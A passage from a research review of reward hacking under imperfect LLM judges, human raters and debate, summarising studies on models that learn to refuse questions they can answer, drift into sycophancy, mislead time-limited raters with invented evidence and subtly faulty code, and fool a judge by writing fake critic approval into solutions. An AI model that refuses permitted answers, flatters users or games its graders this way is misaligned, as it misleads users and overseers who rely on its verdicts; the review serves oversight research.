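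Some models that learn to refuse also get worse at answering when forced to. On NQ-open, the answer key compared answers with a few short accepted phrases and wrongly rejected 37–39% of the correct ones, across all kinds of question. In four of six Qwen runs with this key, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, those models got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% before training. False rejections can therefore do harm whether they come from a judge or a badly made key.

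The models trained with Sonnet as the judge never refused to name a capital they had known. Sonnet's knowledge may not be the only reason, because Sonnet kept its default threshold. When the small judge with the correct answers had to be as strict as the other judges, the Llama models trained with it also refused to name many capitals of former states.

### Why the usual measurements and a panel miss it

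A developer would normally check a model's accuracy and how often it abstains. Both can look fine even when the model has almost stopped answering one kind of question. Among the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions, Llama knew the answers to 11 about capitals of former states, so refusing all 11 would raise its abstention rate by only 1.5 points. In the experiment with the lenient grader, the models that refused 90% of the longer list abstained on 6% of questions overall, compared with 8% for the other models.

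Strict judges mostly move refusals from one kind of question to another. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges refused to answer 25.5 questions whose answers they knew, and models trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same abstention rate. The loss can also appear at a setting a developer would have good reason to choose. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama earned about the same true reward as at the default setting and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it refused 42% of the questions about former-state capitals, with a range of 10% to 68% across five runs.

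Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, the judge be given answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and its rejections counted for each kind of question. For Llama, these counts predicted fairly well how the kinds would rank by how often models later refused them at the strict settings, but hardly predicted the ranking at the more lenient setting.

A panel of five judges made the same mistake. Its majority vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 capitals, and the trained models refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges came from different companies but often rejected the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. The judges on Zhou's panel also shared a weakness, but theirs was accepting convincing wrong sums.

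In half of the mistakes that all nine of Kohli's judges made, they saw a contradiction between two sentences where most people saw none. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to combine votes depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend using a few trusted examples to find out which is the case.

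The panel was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could have been more lenient without accepting more wrong answers than a single judge at a moderately strict setting. It would then have rejected only two of the 12 capitals for one model and four for the other, while single judges rejected between four and eight. Yue and Vance did not train with this more lenient panel, so their result shows only that a panel doesn't help when it is as strict as a single judge.

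### Habits of form

A model can write a long answer to any question, so training that rewards length should also lengthen its answers to new questions. One scripted grader accepted most wrong answers of five or more words, and in all eight runs the models trained with it also gave long answers to new questions. Yue and Vance compared such effects by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

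| What the grader did | Effect on new questions ÷ effect on training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers picked by a hash | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers to recognisable kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Changing the form of a model's answers can correct some of its mistakes. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, and its answers were about twice as long as before. Among the questions it still answered, it corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes, compared with 12% after training with the key. The grading was lenient in a few cases, but most of the 14 answers that Yue and Vance read clearly corrected a year or place.

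The worst case was a smaller model trained without the penalty for moving away from its starting point. It answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted that sentence.

Persuasive style probably carries over in the same way. A confident tone, an orderly layout or a plausible explanation can accompany any answer, so a judge that rewards them on one question encourages them on the next. The third row of the table partly supports this. Wrong answers that appeal to every judge carried over more than those that appeal to one, and the answers' form and the kind of question explained half to two-thirds of the effect. But these answers were at most 32 tokens long, and Yue and Vance did not measure persuasiveness. Zhou's experiment gives more direct evidence, because its policy's wrong sums on new questions also became more convincing to judges that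 had not trained it.

### A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

If a judge's knowledge of individual facts hardly carries over to new questions, a grader without that knowledge may do almost as well. Yue and Vance built one by having each untrained model answer every training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they used that answer as the key for the question. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This took 24,000 short answers and no judge.

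Across the six combinations of model and question collection, models trained on this vote earned an average true reward 0.2 points lower than models trained with the real answer key (95% interval: 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). They refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge. Models trained with better-informed graders still scored higher than those trained on the vote, by 2.0 points with Sonnet and 3.1 points with the judge that had the correct answers.

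The vote fails when a model is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded many wrong answers. The result was 3.4 points below the result with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right number takes labelled questions, and 100 of them gave only a rough estimate.

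Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, propose a reason why such votes can work, based on mathematics problems. An update combines the effects of many questions, so errors that push the model in unrelated directions largely cancel. They measured how closely the direction of an update matched the one correct verdicts would give, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Reversing a random 20% of the correct verdicts left the match at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule, so that the longest right answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it, cut the match to 0.29. The majority vote's errors, like the random ones, left the match at about 1.

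This also fits the results on capitals, where rejections that followed a recognisable pattern did far more damage than scattered ones. But a good match at each step doesn't guarantee the same final model. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of test problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with the vote and 84.5% with the key.

### When the vote changes with the model

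Yue and Vance took their vote once, before training. Most methods of this kind count the votes again at every step, so the model can raise its reward by making its own answers more alike. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show where this leads. If the most common answer has probability p, fully optimising for one round of votes raises it to

p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

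where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps move only part of the way. The formula doesn't contain the truth, so a wrong answer that starts in the lead gains just as quickly as a right one. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise describes training on votes as a race between the leading answers, and offers a way to predict in advance which questions are still open.

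In He and colleagues' main experiment, a small Qwen model trained on its own votes at first matched one trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adjusting the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained on 25 individual problems with a related reward for confidence. In 22 of them, the model only became surer of its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

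Training on one problem could still help with others. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard test problems where the most common answer had been wrong. After training, the most common answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Training seems to carry over to new questions more in mathematics than it does with separate facts.

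The starting model matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, majority voting reliably improved only the models with extra training in mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a collapsed model keeps putting the same wrong answer in the answer box while its reasoning stays largely orderly. The model's scores on programming and general knowledge tests changed little after the collapse, so those tests would not have revealed it.

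A vote taken before training prevents the model from earning reward this way, but it may also teach the model less. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced far less of the improvement that correct verdicts would give. Yue and Vance's runs lasted only 120 steps, so we can't tell from them whether a fixed vote stays safe in much longer runs.

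Other safeguards keep the moving vote but monitor training for signs of failure. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers. This method still requires some ground truth, though much less than an answer key for every training question.

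## Human raters, persuasive wrong answers and sycophancy

People supply many of the verdicts that developers train models on. These raters lack the time to check every answer, and they may mark down a correct answer that contradicts their beliefs.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually stands in for the raters while the policy trains. A policy that learns to fool the reward model may or may not fool people too, and finding out requires a new test with human raters.

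### Three minutes to check a long passage

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on two tasks. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens and take roughly 15 minutes to read, but the raters had only 3 minutes. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, and the raters had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on test cases they wrote.

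The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues based the ground truth on the verdicts of people who had read the passages without a time limit, and on an average of 34 tests per program.

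They trained the reading policy, based on Llama-2-7B, with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. For programming, they used no human verdicts and rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

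Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed, with approval in percentage points and the other measures in per cent. Wen and colleagues calculated the share of wrong answers that raters accepted using only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
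|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

After training with the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The table also shows roughly which answers gained the extra approval. A mistaken verdict either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, then, as a share of all answers,

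rise in accepted wrong answers = (change in approval + change in mistaken verdicts) ÷ 2.

This gives about 11, 8 and 14 points for the three rows, while approval rose by 6, 9 and 14. Wrong answers therefore account for nearly all the extra approval, and in the first row the raters also accepted fewer right answers than before. Zhou found the same pattern with a model as the judge.

The raters did not become careless after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes when judging the trained model, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result.

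As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the policies with rewards for actual correctness. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted grew much less. So the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

The reading policy already invented evidence before training, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. Some early arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the policy's arguments defended the same answer throughout and supported it better. One argued that open-access journals would bring publishers more money, citing figures for gains to the British and Australian economies. The rater accepted this wrong answer and gave the statistics as a reason. Model judges are similarly swayed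 by informative answers about images.

Some arguments quoted the passage selectively, which is harder to catch than made-up evidence because the quotation is real. Others made a subtle error about cause and effect. Raters need time to find either flaw, and three minutes is too short to read the surrounding text.

The trained programming policy wrote faulty programs that passed all three to five tests a rater typically tried. In one case, its program passed only 27% of the official tests but every test the rater wrote, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained policy's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found the code harder to follow and relied more on testing. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters usually look for first, such as reading past the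 end of a list.

Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it didn't expose the errors either. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little better than guessing.

### What the reward model could see

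*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code for these experiments and found two serious problems with the reading task. One was that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the passage.

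The policy could hardly check anything either, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the questions. In their own run of the original code, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

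They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. Both models received the whole passage, the policy reasoned before answering, and Llama-3.1-8B replaced the older Llama 2, which could not handle such long texts. Training now taught the policy to read the passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose. They argued that real raters don't have time to check a long passage for every answer, and that a reward model without the passage imitates this. They also said that common training software shortens inputs, and that developers with little computing power still have to accept this. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices and presents its training as standard practice. In the earlier debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges who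 lacked the full text could at least see which quotations were genuine.

The reading results are informative about blind judges. The reward model couldn't see the passage, and the arguments the policy learned from its rewards also persuaded people who had the passage but lacked time. The critics are right that the results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, since a competent developer would give both models the passage.

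Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, but the judge–truth gap can grow without such a fall, as it did in Wen and colleagues' results. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human raters.

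This criticism applies less to the programming results. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues think this explains some of the effect but would be surprised if it explained most of it, and they did not retrain a programming policy to check. The reward in this task reflected correctness only on the two easiest tests, and the policy learned to pass easy tests.

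### When the rater's belief stands in for the truth

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear or already believe at the cost of accuracy. Unlike persuasion, it doesn't change the rater's opinion. If raters compare an answer with their own beliefs, a model earns reward for agreeing with them whether or not those beliefs are true.

Suppose 100 users each state a belief, and 70 of them are right. The users approve every answer that agrees with them and half of the answers that correct them. A policy that always answers correctly earns 70 + 15 = 85 approvals, while one that always agrees earns 100 but is right only 70 times. Agreeing earns at least as much on every question, so the policy has the same incentive to agree even when it is certain that the user is wrong.

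The classic evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, even though they could name the real poet when asked.

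To find out whether raters encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and two responses to each, one that corrected the user and explained why and one that agreed convincingly. Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2, a reward model trained on comparisons, scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing response higher for 95% of all misconceptions.

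This experiment tests persuasion at least as much as sycophancy. The crowd-workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, as the users had, though some may have shared them. Each agreeing response was also the one that another preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more convincing than a typical one.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two responses. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response they chose. But truthfulness also raised the probability that a response was chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

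Agreeing with the user is often right, so a preference for agreement is not always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated true claims from false ones. They used a model to grade how much each response agreed with the user in three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment (which has raters from five countries). The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more than the other one, minus how often it agreed less.

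| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses in a pair most often agreed with the user to the same degree. The results show that people don't always reward flattery. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. A policy trained on this preference may still learn simply to agree if it can't tell valid claims from invalid ones.

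Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters judge responses to their own messages, so a person with a mistaken belief also rates the response to it. HH-RLHF's crowd-workers only acted as if they had written the requests. This difference may explain the 23-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, though the datasets also differ in their topics and the models that wrote the responses.

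### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that gave more weight to user feedback. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) blames too much focus on short-term feedback for making the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

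The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but a user who is pleased to hear that a bad plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so they partly measure the same kind of feedback that the model was trained on. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

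Over the following weekend, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it is not a controlled experiment. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and training data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up reward.

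### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how often 14 models agree when they shouldn't. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that called for correction or caution. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. They graded the responses with a model that had matched human verdicts about 92% of the time in earlier checks.

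Models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with some Claude models near the low end. Training on human feedback therefore does not have to produce high rates. On average, models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

Many assistants now store information about their users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. When a long conversation about mathematics and science separated the profile from the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

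These tests used only text, so a model may have agreed with the user because it didn't know the right answer. When a user calls a blue car in a photograph red, a vision-language model can check the image. But it may still agree, since the judges in Park and colleagues' experiment often perceived a detail correctly and then approved a response that got it wrong. A fair test would ask about the car's colour with and without the user's false claim. A model that answers "blue" without the claim and "red" with it has perceived the colour correctly and deferred to the user.

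### How much the reward adds

Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found that it was already sycophantic at the start. They conclude that pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) and fine-tuning on example responses probably contributed to this. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But there was no comparison run with a different reward, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the preference model rewarding agreement.

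Selecting responses with the same preference model reduced sycophancy in some tests but left much of it in place. When the preference model chose the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes and accepted suggested wrong answers less often than unselected ones. They were still more sycophantic than the responses it chose when it was given a request for truthful answers. In a harder test, the policy had instructions to be sycophantic, and the preference model chose from 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

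The best-controlled evidence comes from an experiment in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the judge's instructions. They had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rules rewarded sycophancy anyway. For example, the one for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also wrote rules that favoured its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each set of rules, with a model as the judge.

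For all 20 values, the policy agreed inappropriately more often when the rules favoured the value than when they favoured its opposite. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under a judge with neutral instructions. The average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. The difference for supportiveness reached 6 points.

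The reward therefore caused some of the sycophancy, but the differences are small compared with the 38% under neutral instructions. That rate may reflect the model's behaviour before this training, or the neutral judge's preference for agreement. The researchers also chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Of 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

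## Training two debaters against each other before a weaker judge

Debate gives a second model a reason to point out the flaws in a persuasive answer, which nobody had in the experiments on human raters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to argue against each other and rewarding the one that convinces a human judge. They hoped the opponent would expose errors that the judge could not have found alone.

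### Revealing an image one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues first tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit that is hidden from the judge. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing a pixel to the judge, up to a total of four or six, and each pixel must contain ink. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from random inked pixels.

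A search program, not a trained model, chose each debater's pixels by simulating thousands of continuations of the game. In the main version, the dishonest side had to name its false digit in advance, and the judge chose between the two named digits. The honest side had to beat all nine possible false digits. In a harder version, the dishonest side named no digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The table shows how often the true digit won, in per cent.

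| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, lie not fixed | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Holding the liar to one wrong digit accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and about two-thirds with four. The honest side then only has to find pixels that rule out that digit. The side that moved second also had an advantage, which matters later because a critic always speaks after the model it criticises.

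The lies that still worked were mostly false claims of an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. The honest debater could not prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Genuine evidence can therefore still mislead a judge if the rules exclude the evidence that would settle the question.

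A debater can select pixels but can't invent them, a restriction Irving and colleagues consider essential. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. Sentences about an image have the same problem, since a false one is as easy to write as a true one.

A judge can trust a claim more if the opponent can test it. In a second game, two people debate in words whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Suppose one says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the other says it is a blade of grass. The first replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which one of them reveals. A debater who lies about a pixel's colour could be exposed immediately, so the judge can believe such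 claims even when nobody reveals the pixel. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game, though they played it only informally. The debaters in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment described images to a blind judge without any such check.

### Quotations that the judge can trust

A checked quotation is the equivalent of a pixel for text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. A program marked whether each quotation matched the story. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes such quotations as giving the judge "some ground truth". The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer out of two, in per cent.

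| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of what the judge was missing. A quotation that matches the story can still be taken out of context, as happened in Wen and colleagues' reading task, but in a debate the opponent can quote the surrounding text.

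Khan, Hughes and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for training, which also selects for persuasion, but these tests didn't change any model's weights.

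Debate helped less when the judge already had the evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge, and debate beat having the judge answer alone but did not beat giving the judge the article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images that the judge could see, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone.

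Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this was a weak test because half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also let the model choose its side. The judge then believed a lone consultant equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When the model faced an opponent, the judge accepted its right answers slightly less often and its wrong answers much less often. As a training reward, debate should therefore reinforce fewer of a model's existing mistakes than consultancy.

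### Debate as a reinforcement learning reward

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained the debaters with DPO on questions about stories. It still assigned each debater an answer, and it measured the judge's accuracy rather than whether the policy learned to solve problems.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, does test this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The experiment used the competition mathematics problems and the weaker judge described earlier, and the judge's weights never changed.

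One policy plays both the answerer, which writes a solution, and the critic, which reads the solution and argues against it. Both can reason privately first, but the judge sees only the finished texts. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is right. If six favour the answerer, the answerer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Roughly half of each training batch updates the policy as the answerer, and the rest updates it as the critic. Kenton and colleagues care only about the first solution, so a developer would use the answerer alone after training.

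One comparison trained the answerer on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, and the other rewarded the answerer for matching the answer key.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the first section's invented example, the MCC starts at 0.59. It rises to 0.62 if the policy gets more answers right and falls to 0.41 if its wrong answers become more convincing, even though the judge accepts 66 answers in both cases.

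The MCC also accounts for right answers that a critic persuades the judge to reject, which the judge–truth gap can miss. When the judge rejects as many right answers as it accepts wrong ones, the gap is zero even if many verdicts are wrong.

The MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between rewards from the judge alone and rewards from the answer key.

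After peaking, accuracy stayed high under debate but declined for the lone answerer. This matters more than the 2-point difference because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. The comparison also rests on only three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. Debate was trained at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of its training went to writing solutions, so slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Training a lone answerer at the lower rate would test this.

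The policies' texts give more direct evidence that the critic mattered. The lone answerer learned to write fake commentary by the judge or an imaginary critic into its solutions, doing so in about 90% of them after 30% of training and in almost all by 60%. In one problem, nine letters are each placed on top of a pile for a secretary to type. The policy had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, knowing only that letter 8 had been typed by lunchtime. It answered 128, adding that the critic "can't find flaws" and that the logic was sound, and the judge agreed. The correct answer is 704, because the policy had assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, when it could also arrive later or have been typed already.

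With a real critic, the answerer did not develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it minimised an expression by using a value the variables could not take. The critic pointed out the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge confirmed it and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

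Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one sped up reward hacking, and making the policy write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques in early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, and the answerer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, training on debate with current models leads to reward hacking by default.

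Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capitals to insist that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Its original instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the answerer reply to the critique raised final accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply, although the replies were full of accusations and capital letters. Replies gave no benefit with the normal judge.

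Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment in which the answerer improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse. The answerer could already solve most of its problems before training. An answerer's accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse, as long as better solutions still earn more reward on average than worse ones.

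Kenton and colleagues also trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The critic can therefore identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge.

### Does the judge check a critique or take it as testimony?

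*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines how judges use critiques, without training any model. A stronger model answers a programming or logic problem, and a critic (a second copy of the model) says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is right. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' critic, this one can agree with the answer without penalty.

The measure is macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly. If 60.8% of answers are right, such a judge is correct 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 37.8%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated account that adds mathematics, gives the following scores, shown here in per cent.

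| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
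| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
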